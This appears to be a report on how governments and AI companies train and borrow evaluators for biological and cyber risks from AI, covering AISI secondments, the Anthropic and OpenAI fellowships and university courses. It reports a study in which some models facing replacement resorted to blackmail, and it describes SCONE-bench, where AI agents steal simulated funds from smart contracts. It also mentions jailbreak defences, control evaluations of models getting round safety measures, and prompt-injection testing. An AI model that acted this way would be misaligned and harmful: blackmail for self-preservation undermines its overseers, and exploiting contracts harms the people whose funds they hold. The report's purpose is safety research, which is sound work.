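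## Secondments and other temporary posts at government AI institutes

A secondment lets a virologist or penetration tester join a government team that tests AI models without giving up their existing job. A secondee at AISI could help produce test results, whereas Horizon's fellows mostly work with people who read them. AISI has offered research posts as secondments since at least 2024 but does not appear to have published how many people took them up. The British government's best-documented secondment scheme mainly fills policy posts.

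### Who employs and pays a secondee

A secondee works for a host organisation but remains employed by their home organisation. The British terms are clearest in the DSIT Fellowship, a scheme for outside experts run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department until July 2026. DSIT told applicants in its 2026–27 brochure that they would stay on their employer's payroll and have to follow the Civil Service Code. DSIT reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, up to the pay band of an equivalent civil servant.

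Suppose the cap for a full-time post were £75,000. A university that paid a virologist £60,000 would recover the whole salary, but a security firm that paid a penetration tester £110,000 would have to cover £35,000 a year. The fellowship is "zero-cost" professional development for the employer, as DSIT describes it, only if the fellow's salary is within the cap, and even then the employer has to find someone to do the fellow's work.

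The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published equivalent terms for its own secondees. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, lists a base salary of £61,620 and a technical allowance of at least £43,380 for a direct employee at the middle grade. Few security firms could afford to lend anyone if AISI reimbursed only the base salary, but it could match many private salaries if it also covered the allowance. AISI also warns that secondees may get different benefits from direct employees, presumably because their home employer still provides their pension and leave.

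In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised a senior research post lasting 12 to 24 months, for at least four days a week. One of the four areas of work was capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI encouraged people who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules to apply anyway, because it might be able to second them from their current employer or from "a third party organisation".

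A secondment arranged through a third party could be one in name only. If an organisation hires someone only to lend them to AISI, that person has no earlier job to return to and no colleagues there who expect to learn from them. A count of secondees would therefore need to separate these people from those such as a lecturer who returns to the same department after 18 months.

### Loans, fixed-term contracts and academic collaboration

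Civil servants who join the AI Security Institute (AISI) temporarily from another department come on loan. AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio- Level 6 Low* uses "secondment" only for staff of accredited public bodies outside the departments, although AISI has used the word more widely elsewhere. A scientist at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, is a civil servant and would come on loan, whereas a university virologist would come on secondment. Civil servants must get their department's agreement before they apply. The two departments and the civil servant then agree the terms, including the grade at which the civil servant will return.

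| Arrangement | Employer during the work | Length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Home organisation | 12 to 24 months in AISI's 2024 posts | The person normally returns to their employer |
| Loan | Home department | 12 to 24 months in AISI's 2024 posts | The person returns at an agreed grade |
| Fixed-term appointment | AISI's parent department | 12 to 24 months in AISI's 2024 posts | The contract ends and the person needs a new job |
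| Academic collaboration | University | Usually 4 to 6 months | The project ends, and the academic has never left |

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) sometimes offered several of these arrangements for the same job. In 2024 it sought four people at salaries of £85,000 to £115,000, who could join on a fixed-term contract, a loan or a secondment. Someone on a fixed-term contract has no job waiting elsewhere, so they may be more likely than a secondee to remain an evaluator, but they also take a larger personal risk.

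AISI labelled these 2024 posts "not fair and open", a civil service term for appointments made without the usual open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The paper describes these exemptions as a way to get highly specialist skills for a fixed period, and gives the example of a request from DSIT. The request may have concerned AISI, but DSIT had other specialist teams.

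In an academic collaboration, the researcher stays at their university. The AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement* invited proposals on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluation, with funding or computing power decided case by case. The academic's role could range from hands-on research to advice, and the two sides would publish their results. One early project, with Sergey Levine at Berkeley, aimed to reduce deception in AI models. An academic could learn a lot about testing this way, but would probably see less of the institute's confidential work than a secondee.

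AISI also funds outside research through grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. AISI staff advise some of the researchers. The money supports alignment research, so it adds few people, if any, to the teams that test for biological and cyber risks.

### Security vetting

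Everyone who joins the AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a criminal record check and the government's baseline check, which covers identity, employment history and the right to work. The biological and cyber teams require further vetting. AISI's recent advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* requires Security Check (SC) clearance, for which officials also check security records and the person's finances. The virologist needs SC and then Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the person's private life.

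AISI's guidance on UK residence is inconsistent. Both advertisements give five years as the normal minimum for SC clearance, but AISI's *Careers* page gives two. For Developed Vetting, the virologist's advertisement and the *Careers* page both give about ten years, stricter than the five years out of ten AISI has given elsewhere. AISI describes these periods as usual, so it may make exceptions. Applicants would do best to follow the advertisement for their own post.

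The residence rules remove much of the flexibility that secondment offers foreigners. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But a German virologist who moved to London three years ago would probably fail the residence test for Developed Vetting, whether she was seconded or hired directly.

Vetting also takes up a larger share of a short posting than of a long career. AISI sponsors the application, but the checks for Developed Vetting can take months. If a secondee began a 12-month posting on unclassified work and got clearance after four months, only eight months would remain for the most sensitive evaluations. Someone on loan from Dstl may already have the clearance. AISI lists existing clearance as an advantage for the virologist post, along with experience at bodies such as Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency.

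### AISI's biological and cyber teams

AISI has grown quickly. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, began in June 2023 and had 14 researchers at the time of a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament. In June 2026, AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*). Its budget is £66 million a year (AI Security Institute, *About*).

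Only some of the technical staff test for biological or cyber risks. Others work on alignment, safeguards against misuse, AI's influence over people's opinions, or how society can adapt. When AISI advertised for a new co-leader of its chemical and biological team, it described a group of around 20, which would be about a tenth of its current staff. In August 2026 AISI said the team would greatly increase the range and complexity of its evaluations over the next year, so it may already be larger.

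The team tests general language models, open-source tools and specialised models for biology and chemistry. The virologist will help decide what to test, and will judge whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or merely sounds plausible. AISI wants at least nine working days a fortnight, so an academic could not easily do the job alongside a normal teaching load.

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests models' hacking ability, how long they can work unaided and how well they can do AI research. It builds the cyber ranges and capture-the-flag tasks, tests models before release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI calls the team small but does not give its size. GCHQ is an obvious source of cyber evaluators on secondment. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, but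 AISI does not say whether he or anyone on the team came on secondment.

### How many people come, go back or stay

Searches of AISI's pages and job advertisements, parliamentary answers and freedom-of-information releases found no figures on AISI's secondees, their home organisations or its staff turnover, or on how many secondees returned to their employers and how many stayed at AISI.

Parliamentary answers give little information about secondments to AISI. In March 2025 the minister Clark (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, reported that DSIT had taken no secondees since July 2024 from four named political think tanks, which are unlikely to employ virologists. A year later, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about AISI's capacity and resources by describing its international partnerships, but gave no staffing figures.

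One freedom-of-information requester asked for much of the missing data, namely the number of people seconded from technology and AI companies since July 2024 and each person's employer, dates, funding and duties. The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies* records that the archives held no such information. The requester may have asked other public bodies the same questions, but a search found no published reply from DSIT. An earlier release by DSIT (2024) covered the whole department's funding and workforce in 2023, and DSIT withheld part of the information.

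Secondments from AI companies raise a conflict of interest because AISI tests those companies' products. An engineer on secondment from an AI developer would still depend on that developer for their career, and might see unreleased results about its competitors. AISI could keep the engineer away from tests of competitors' models, but in a small team this would leave them with less to do. MPs are already alert to such conflicts. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, challenged a decision to let Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. Clifford is not a secondee, but anyone on a company's payroll would face the same objection at AISI.

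Changes among AISI's leaders are easier to follow. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time job as chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons and took an advisory role. In June, AISI was also looking for a new director, with a non-binding expectation that they would stay for at least three years. These cases are too few and too senior to indicate the turnover rate among the people who run the tests.

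### The DSIT Fellowship

The DSIT Fellowship shows in much more detail how the British government uses secondees, but few of its placements resemble evaluation. It lasts 12 months and is strictly part-time. Applicants must have a British employer and a connection, such as an award or a fellowship, with one of nine partner organisations, which include the Royal Society, the Academy of Medical Sciences and the trade body techUK. It is mainly for mid-career and senior people, so a virologist in a first research post would struggle to qualify.

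Applicants for the 2026–27 cohort wrote a statement of up to 300 words and then talked to the teams they might join. Each fellow helps design their placement. DSIT provides an induction, quarterly days for the whole cohort and a contact outside the host team. techUK's *DSIT opportunities* describes an earlier round with 25 places for people from the technology industry, and DSIT listed 33 possible placements for 2026–27.

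None of the 33 placements was at AISI. Eight were in AI, on subjects such as copyright, regulation and computing infrastructure. The closest to AISI's work was for a "Frontier AI Fellow" in the Government Office for Science, who would advise on what AI can do and contribute to AISI-led policy work on AI risks. Another fellow would study AI's effects on jobs, partly with AISI's analysts. In biology, the most relevant placement was in pandemic advice, where the fellow would explain epidemiology to officials. Fellows in these posts might use AISI's test results but would not learn to run the tests.

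One earlier fellow, Asiya Khan from the University of Plymouth, joined a DSIT team that tracked risks from AI and moved to AISI when the department reorganised. She worked there part-time on ways to measure harm from AI, and led projects on recording the risks of autonomous robots and on international laws to protect people online. She described her work as risk analysis and did not mention testing models for biological or cyber abilities.

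The part-time rule is probably the main obstacle. A fellow who spent two days a week in government would work less than half the time AISI wants from its virologist, but could still review test questions or help score difficult answers. A fellowship designed for that work could suit senior virologists who would never leave their laboratories for a year.

### After the 2026 reorganisation

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July 2026, along with the break-up of DSIT, whose other functions went to several departments. The government's *AI Security Institute* page confirms that AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, although AISI's careers page still names DSIT.

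The change came at an awkward time for the DSIT Fellowship, as DSIT had planned to confirm its new fellows in the summer and start their placements in the autumn. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had still not decided where to move parts of the former department. Some host teams may therefore have been unable to take their fellows on time, and it is not clear which department would run another round.

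AISI's secondments do not depend on the fellowship, so they can continue under the Cabinet Office. But a civil servant who moved from DSIT to the new business and science department would now need a loan agreement between that department and the Cabinet Office to join AISI.

### Temporary experts in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed, can borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law that allows Horizon to pay fellows in federal agencies. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. Universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits can lend staff, and the agency and the lender agree how to split the cost. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so CAISI could borrow a virologist from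 a state university but would need another route to bring in a penetration tester from a security firm.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has its own rules for "seconded national experts". Most come from the governments of member states. Their employers continue to pay their salaries, and the Commission normally adds a living allowance. A secondment initially lasts six months to two years, and the Commission can normally extend it to a total of four years. The Commission also hires contract agents, who are its own temporary employees and have no home organisation to return to.

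Both systems allow a longer stay than the 24 months AISI advertised in 2024. The British system seems more open to industry, because DSIT has recruited secondees through techUK. Without a figure for AISI, we cannot say which of the three institutions relies most on borrowed staff.

### Sharing knowledge and losing evaluators

The case for secondment is that it trains evaluators who then take their skills back to their employers. A virologist who returns to her university after 18 months at AISI could teach students to build evaluations with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and advise other researchers on which biological models need testing. A security specialist who returns to GCHQ would know how attackers might use the newest models. Secondment can also attract people who would never apply for a permanent job at AISI because they would have to give up a laboratory or a secure career.

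Universities would get less of this benefit than security agencies. Evaluators see unreleased models, and AISI expects its virologist to work within classified limits where necessary, so a returning academic could pass on general methods but not the most important results. Someone returning to Dstl could use more of what they had learned, because their new and old teams would both have clearance. DSIT's list of what employers gain from its fellowship mostly covers policy analysis, regulation and contacts in government, so it is poor evidence that technical knowledge returns with the fellow.

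The argument against secondments is that the team loses people on a fixed schedule, however useful they have become. Suppose secondees fill five posts in a team of 20, and each newcomer needs three months to become productive. With one-year terms, five people leave every year, and their replacements spend a total of 15 months learning the job, or about 6% of the team's working time. With two-year terms, the loss is about 3%. Some departures are much more disruptive than the average, though. If two of the five are the team's only virologists and they leave together, some biological tests may have to stop.

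How much these losses matter depends on how long permanent staff stay. If permanent evaluators typically left after two years, perhaps for better-paid jobs at AI companies, the team would lose no more when a two-year secondee left, and it could plan for the departure more easily because it would know the date in advance. If permanent staff typically stayed for five years, filling a post with two-year secondees would mean training two or three people over that period instead of one. AISI could settle much of this argument by publishing its staff turnover.

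Secondment also suits some jobs better than others. A virologist who writes questions, marks answers and advises on threat models can contribute before mastering the software. An engineer who maintains the testing system becomes more valuable with each model tested, because much of the work requires understanding earlier results. AISI would lose less by borrowing specialists for two years each, with a few weeks' overlap, than by limiting its core engineers to two-year terms.

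## Fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each pay outside researchers to spend four or five months on AI safety projects, mentored by company staff. Some of Anthropic's fellows have built cyber evaluations. But over a third of its past fellows then joined the company, whose models AISI and third-party evaluators test. The programme may therefore both train evaluators and draw them away from independent testing.

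### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

Anthropic started its fellowship programme in March 2025 as a pilot, mainly for mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. It initially planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and wanted each to write a research paper as first or joint first author. Dangerous-capability evaluation was one of the subjects on offer. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part, according to Anthropic's current call for applications.

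By May 2026 the programme had five streams: AI safety, AI security, economics and society, reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error) and the performance of machine-learning systems. Some projects aim to make models more capable, so an Anthropic fellow is no longer necessarily a safety researcher. USC Viterbi, an engineering school in Los Angeles, listed AI security among the streams for the cohort due to start in January 2027.

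Fellows in the security stream receive $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, according to Anthropic's May advertisement. The American rate is about $16,700 a month, more than three times the $5,000 that MATS offered in autumn 2026, although MATS also covered housing and meals. Each fellow can spend about $15,000 a month on computing. Over four months, the American stipend and computing come to roughly $127,000 per fellow, excluding the cost of mentors' time.

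Mentors propose projects, and each fellow chooses one to develop with its mentor. Potential mentors in security include Nicholas Carlini and Newton Cheng, who also work on Anthropic's tests of what its models can do in a cyberattack. Applicants must be fluent in Python, but they don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. Anthropic particularly values people who have done penetration testing or reported software flaws for a reward. It does not sponsor visas, so fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, whereas MATS accepts people of any nationality.

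Fellows mostly work with open models and companies' public interfaces, and Anthropic expects a public output such as a paper. Other researchers can therefore repeat the work, and fellows have something to show employers, which MATS's biosecurity fellows may lack. But fellows may get little practice with unreleased models or with versions whose misuse filters the developer has switched off, both of which AISI's evaluators work with.

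The programme has a security stream but no biology stream. Anthropic looks for a strong background in computer science, mathematics or physics, and none of the research areas in its current call is biological. A virologist who programs well could apply and learn general evaluation methods, but would be more likely to find a biological project at MATS.

### Measuring attacks and building defences

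Only some of the security projects teach fellows to run dangerous-capability evaluations. In one that does, two fellows measured how much money AI agents could steal from financial software. Another fellow developed a defence that responds quickly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. After someone observes a handful of successful jailbreaks, the method blocks whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic used it as a key part of its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are for models that might help someone cause serious harm.

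The jailbreak project produced a better defence, not a capability evaluation, though a fellow on it would have learned a lot about how attackers think. An evaluation team could use someone with either background, but the jailbreak fellow would have more to learn about building and scoring tasks.

A third project falls somewhere in between. Chloe Loughridge and colleagues built reusable software for control evaluations, which test whether safety measures would hold against a model trying to get round them. Anthropic listed this among its past security projects. The fellows practised evaluation, but the attacker in such tests is the model rather than a person using it.

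Anthropic has favoured defence when recruiting. It sought people to speed up "defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure" in its call for fellows starting in May and July 2026. It has not published how many security fellows chose each kind of project, so the number who have learned to measure attack capability is unknown.

### SCONE-bench: putting a price on AI cyberattacks

The financial project, SCONE-bench, is the best-documented example of a fellowship producing a cyber evaluation. In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues set out to measure the economic damage that AI hacking could do. Existing cyber benchmarks reported how many tasks a model completed, which is hard to convert into financial losses. The team therefore used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money automatically. The contracts' code is public, and researchers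 can measure how much an attacker would gain from a flaw by simulating the theft.

The benchmark contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The team took them from a public collection of past attacks and left out those that depended on stolen passwords or on deceiving people. Each test has four steps:

1. The software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment.
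2. The agent receives the contract's code, information about its balances, tools for writing and running programs, and a large supply of simulated currency.
3. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it.
4. The software runs the script and checks whether the agent's balance has risen by at least 0.1 units of the currency, a threshold that rules out tiny trading profits.

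The main score is the dollar value of the stolen money, at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Success rates alone can miss large differences in the amount stolen. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both broke a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also drained other pools of money with the same weakness.

Ten models, given up to eight attempts per contract, together broke 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models might have learned about many of these attacks in training, so the team also looked separately at the 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. The best three models together broke 19 of these and took up to $4.6 million.

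Two contracts account for 92% of that $4.6 million, so one extra success or failure could change a model's score enormously. This also makes fragile the estimate by Xiao and colleagues that the amount the models took had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. The share of contracts broken is steadier evidence of progress, and it rose from 2% to 56% in the same year.

Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw, but a real attacker has to search for one. To imitate this, the team ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218 before wages. Automated theft could therefore barely cover its costs in late 2025, though a better choice of targets would have reduced them.

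The fellows never attacked a live blockchain, but the two new flaws were in contracts that held other people's money, which led to situations that few training exercises would prepare a new evaluator for. The developers of one contract did not answer the team's message. While the team was arranging a rescue, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The team could not find any way to contact the developer of the other contract, and four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

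The benchmark soon needed newer problems. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on 12 attacks that had come to light since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview broke all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This set can therefore no longer show whether a later model is better at finding flaws, although a later model could still steal more from each contract.

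SCONE-bench was a joint project with MATS, which hosted Xiao and Killian. Anthropic also describes them as its own fellows, so adding the two programmes' totals would count them twice.

### How many fellows publish, and how many join Anthropic

Anthropic has published several versions of its results. The earliest, from 11 December 2025, covered only the first cohort, according to Blockchain News.

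| Published | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% of the first cohort published papers | 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
| Call closing in January 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| May 2026 | Over 80% of one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
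| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% of all fellows have published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined to work full-time on AI safety |

The 40% figure in December was for people who had joined the company, and the one in January was for people who had received an offer. Both could be right if nearly everyone accepted. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, 40% was four to six people. The 25–50% range suggests the rate later varied widely between cohorts.

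The newest job figure is the most useful because it covers more people and counts those who actually joined. Anthropic has not said how many of its 200 fellows belong to "past cohorts". If 150 of them do, more than 50 have joined the company, over twice as many people as AISI's chemical and biological team had when AISI last gave a figure. But most of them probably work on other safety problems, since security is only one of the programme's subjects.

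The lower publication figure does not necessarily mean fellows have become less productive. The 200 may include people who are still in the programme or have just left, and their papers may appear later. The 65% also counts "published work", which could include blog posts and software as well as papers. SCONE-bench first appeared as a long blog post with a public benchmark.

These figures don't include how many fellows became evaluators or how long they stayed at Anthropic. The company says it has helped many more find full-time safety jobs elsewhere, but has not given a number or named the employers.

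### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its own fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for people outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) listed safety evaluation and "high-severity misuse domains" among its priorities, along with ethics, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. A biological or cyber evaluation would fit these priorities, but a fellow could also work only on another topic, such as privacy.

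OpenAI said it would consider applicants from cybersecurity, computer science, social science and related fields, but did not mention biology. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, credit for using OpenAI's models and regular contact with an OpenAI mentor. They should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, an AI safety research centre that also runs the workspace there for Anthropic's fellows.

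OpenAI does not give fellows access to its internal systems. They can learn to test its public models, but they probably won't see how the company tests a model before release or decides whether it is safe enough. The announcement doesn't explain whether fellows' findings could affect those decisions. A fellow who found a serious weakness might persuade a mentor to act on it, but would have no formal way to delay a release.

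The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after an investigation in The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in tax filings. The timing made some observers suspicious. OpenAI could have timed the announcement in response to the investigation, but it could hardly have arranged mentors and office space within a few hours, so the timing is weak evidence about why it created the fellowship.

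OpenAI planned to tell successful applicants by 25 July. It does not appear to have published the number of fellows, their names or their projects, so the number working on biosecurity or cyber evaluation is unknown. The fellowship runs until February 2027, so it has no final outcomes yet.

### Whether the fellowships help outside testing

Anthropic said it started its programme because it thought the field needed more researchers and had met many capable engineers who were interested in AI safety but did not know how to move into it. It also said its staff had already completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in a year, which had sped up work on the company's own priorities. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent".

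Third-party evaluators get some benefit from these fellowships. Few non-profits could offer every trainee $15,000 a month for computing or a mentor who has tested some of the world's most capable models. Outsiders can also use some of the results. Anthropic has released the SCONE-bench software and data, which AISI or a university could run on any company's model.

Fellows funded by the companies have still published uncomfortable results. In one Anthropic project, fellows gave 16 leading models from several companies control of email accounts at simulated businesses. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over their goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. SCONE-bench found that an Anthropic model was the best at stealing money. That result is a warning, but it also shows how capable the model is, so it is less convincing evidence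 of the fellows' independence than the blackmail study.

Anthropic still influences what fellows study, because its staff propose the projects and choose the fellows. The company also uses the fellowship to recruit. In both of its 2026 security advertisements, it said that applicants might be a good fit if they were interested in a full-time job there. A fellow hoping for an offer may hesitate to pursue a result that would embarrass Anthropic, even if nobody discourages it.

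How much outside testing loses when Anthropic hires its fellows depends on what they would otherwise have done. Hiring a penetration tester who would have joined AISI is a loss, unless the fellowship also sends another trained person to an outside evaluator, but hiring an engineer who would have stayed at a software company is not. Suppose that 35 of 100 fellows join the company, and that five of them would otherwise have tested models elsewhere. If five of the other 65 become outside evaluators because of what they learned, the number of outside evaluators stays the same. Anthropic could make the effect easier to estimate by publishing how many fellows go to each employer and what they do there.

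Pay affects whether people join the companies or outside evaluators. Some outside evaluators can compete with the companies. METR, for example, advertises a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 a year for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. But METR concentrates on AI systems that might escape control or automate AI research, so it is not a direct substitute for a team of biological or cyber evaluators. AISI's August advertisement offered a virologist at least £105,000 including the technical allowance, much less than METR offers.

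People who take a job at an AI company can still return to outside testing. Tomek Korbak, who has been a mentor at MATS, has worked at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who has worked inside a company knows what to ask for when testing its models from outside. But an evaluator who moves back and forth may be testing the work of former colleagues, and perhaps of a future employer.

Anthropic also has its own reasons to want experts outside the company. Cheng and colleagues wrote that when it released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's ability to write exploits. Academics led two new ones within weeks. For one of them, ExploitBench, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built tests from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. Anthropic ran its own models on the tests and sent the results and full transcripts to Lee and Brumley,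 who verified them. Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code on 21 of the 41. This arrangement, in which Anthropic controls the model but outsiders design the test and can check the evidence, only works if enough experts remain outside the company.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also rejected the argument that each company has to reach the most powerful AI first because its rivals would use it less responsibly.

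Bengio accepted that company staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public, and he said he was not judging those who continued. This matters for evaluation because some dangerous abilities are easier to find with full access to an unreleased model. If every safety-minded evaluator left, the remaining staff might run weaker tests, and outsiders would depend on the company to share the model.

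The case for staying is weaker for a fellow than for an employee. Anthropic's fellows mostly use public tools, and OpenAI's have no internal access, so they gain the advantages Bengio described only if they later take a job. His criticism of safety work applies to some fellows' projects. The jailbreak method became part of the safeguards on Anthropic's released models. If those safeguards prevent serious misuse, the project did some good, but it may also have helped the company release a more powerful model sooner.

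Bengio was also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. Someone who left Anthropic for LawZero would help build a different kind of AI, but would not necessarily add to the number of independent evaluators.

Joe Benton, who had been a mentor on the Loughridge project, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to put too little effort into safety. Benton had been a member of staff, not a fellow, so his move does not show where fellows go.

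No fellow from either programme appears to have publicly reported a move to a third-party evaluator of biological or cyber risks. Some may have moved without announcing it, since evaluators often avoid publicity. The clearest known example of a fellow who continued in cyber evaluation is Winnie Xiao, who co-wrote Anthropic's May 2026 report on Mythos Preview about six months after SCONE-bench appeared. It is unclear from the report whether she had become an employee.

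## University courses, short courses and cyber scholarships

Anthropic and OpenAI pick fellows who can already carry out a research project. Universities and short courses reach people earlier in their careers, but most courses teach only part of what an evaluator needs. Computer science students may test models but learn no biology, and biosecurity students usually learn policy without testing a model. The largest programme, the US CyberCorps scholarship, has more than 5,000 graduates, who must work for the government in return for their degrees.

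### AI safety at Harvard

In autumn 2025 Harvard ran a graduate course on AI safety taught by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI. The syllabus, Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), required proofs, probability, an undergraduate course in machine learning and enough Python to train a simple neural network. Applicants also had to recreate a published AI safety experiment, and the teaching staff used their scores to help decide who got in.

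The class met for two and three-quarter hours a week, with 13 sessions planned. It had 65 students, according to its end-of-term survey (Harvard, 2025). The 32 who answered a question about workload reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class. Class time and outside work together come to a little over 100 hours, about a third of the time in ERA's eight-week fellowship.

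Students got some practice in testing models. At most sessions, a group of about four presented an experiment. For the security session, which had guest lecturers from Anthropic, Barak planned an exercise in which one team would collect jailbreaks and another would study how a model's answers changed with the amount of reasoning it did. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, each group also completed a mini-project, for which Barak offered to reimburse about $50, and a final project, for which he offered $500. Most students spent much less. The $500 would pay for a small automated test, but a few attempts at a cyber range, each with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens, could use it up.

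The syllabus covered economics, military uses of AI and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but it had no session on biosecurity. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak called the course a "tasting menu". Students rated it 4.4 out of 5 overall but gave the feedback on their work only 3.6, and several wanted more problem sets and experiments. The low score for feedback matters for future evaluators because a beginner may not notice that their test measures the wrong thing until someone experienced points it out.

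### University courses on AI and hacking

Some courses are closer to cyber evaluation. Graduate students at the University of Maryland can study how language models find software flaws and how people attack the models themselves. The *CMSC818I Fall2025 Syllabus* (2025) describes classes that are mostly paper presentations and discussion, with a project worth most of the grade. What students learn about evaluation therefore depends heavily on the project they choose.

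The schedule on the University of Maryland's *CMSC818I* page includes a class on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can take control of the agent. AgentDojo measures how vulnerable an agent is to attack, not how well it can attack others, but building either kind of test takes many of the same skills.

Swarthmore College offers undergraduates a better match in autumn 2026. They spend two weeks on a penetration-testing lab while reading two papers on language models that hack. One describes PentestGPT, a system that uses a language model for penetration testing, and the other shows agents exploiting flaws that are already public. The students then propose a final project. Attacking a system by hand while reading about agents that do the same is a good introduction to cyber evaluation, but two weeks is much less than the year of penetration testing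 that AISI gave as an example in one of its advertisements.

The University of California, Santa Barbara's *CMPSC 291G Frontier LLM and Agent* covers what the newest models and agents can do, their security problems and their use in software security. It has two classes a week of nearly two hours each. Students need basic knowledge of both machine learning and system security before they start, and the course could help them combine the two. Enrolment figures for the Maryland, Swarthmore and Santa Barbara courses do not appear to be public, so it is hard to estimate how much the courses add to the supply of evaluators.

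### Biosecurity teaching at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins

Georgetown University's microbiology and immunology department offers a master's degree in biohazardous threat agents and emerging infectious diseases. Brian O'Neil, the biologist who went on to the Horizon Fellowship, took this degree. It is unclear whether the degree covers AI, which Georgetown's profile of O'Neil mentions only as one of Horizon's subjects. A graduate should know a good deal about dangerous pathogens, which is the slower part of a biological evaluator's training, but would probably have to learn model testing elsewhere.

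Johns Hopkins University added a biosecurity module to its undergraduate and graduate protein design courses, giving students some teaching on AI and biosecurity together. Jeff Gray, a professor there, wrote it with Samuel Curtis, a policy researcher with a biology degree. The module came out of Curtis's fellowship at Rosetta Commons, a research community that develops software for modelling and designing proteins. He became its first biosecurity fellow in May 2024.

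The module covers technology policy and the security of DNA synthesis. Students discussed how to balance openness with safety, and Curtis commented on their essays. This is useful for students who may later build biological AI models and have to decide whether to release them. But Curtis does not describe any exercise in testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The students already know how proteins work and may have used AI design tools, so a practical session on evaluating such a tool would be easy to add. For example, they might measure how well the tool redesigns a harmless protein while keeping its function.

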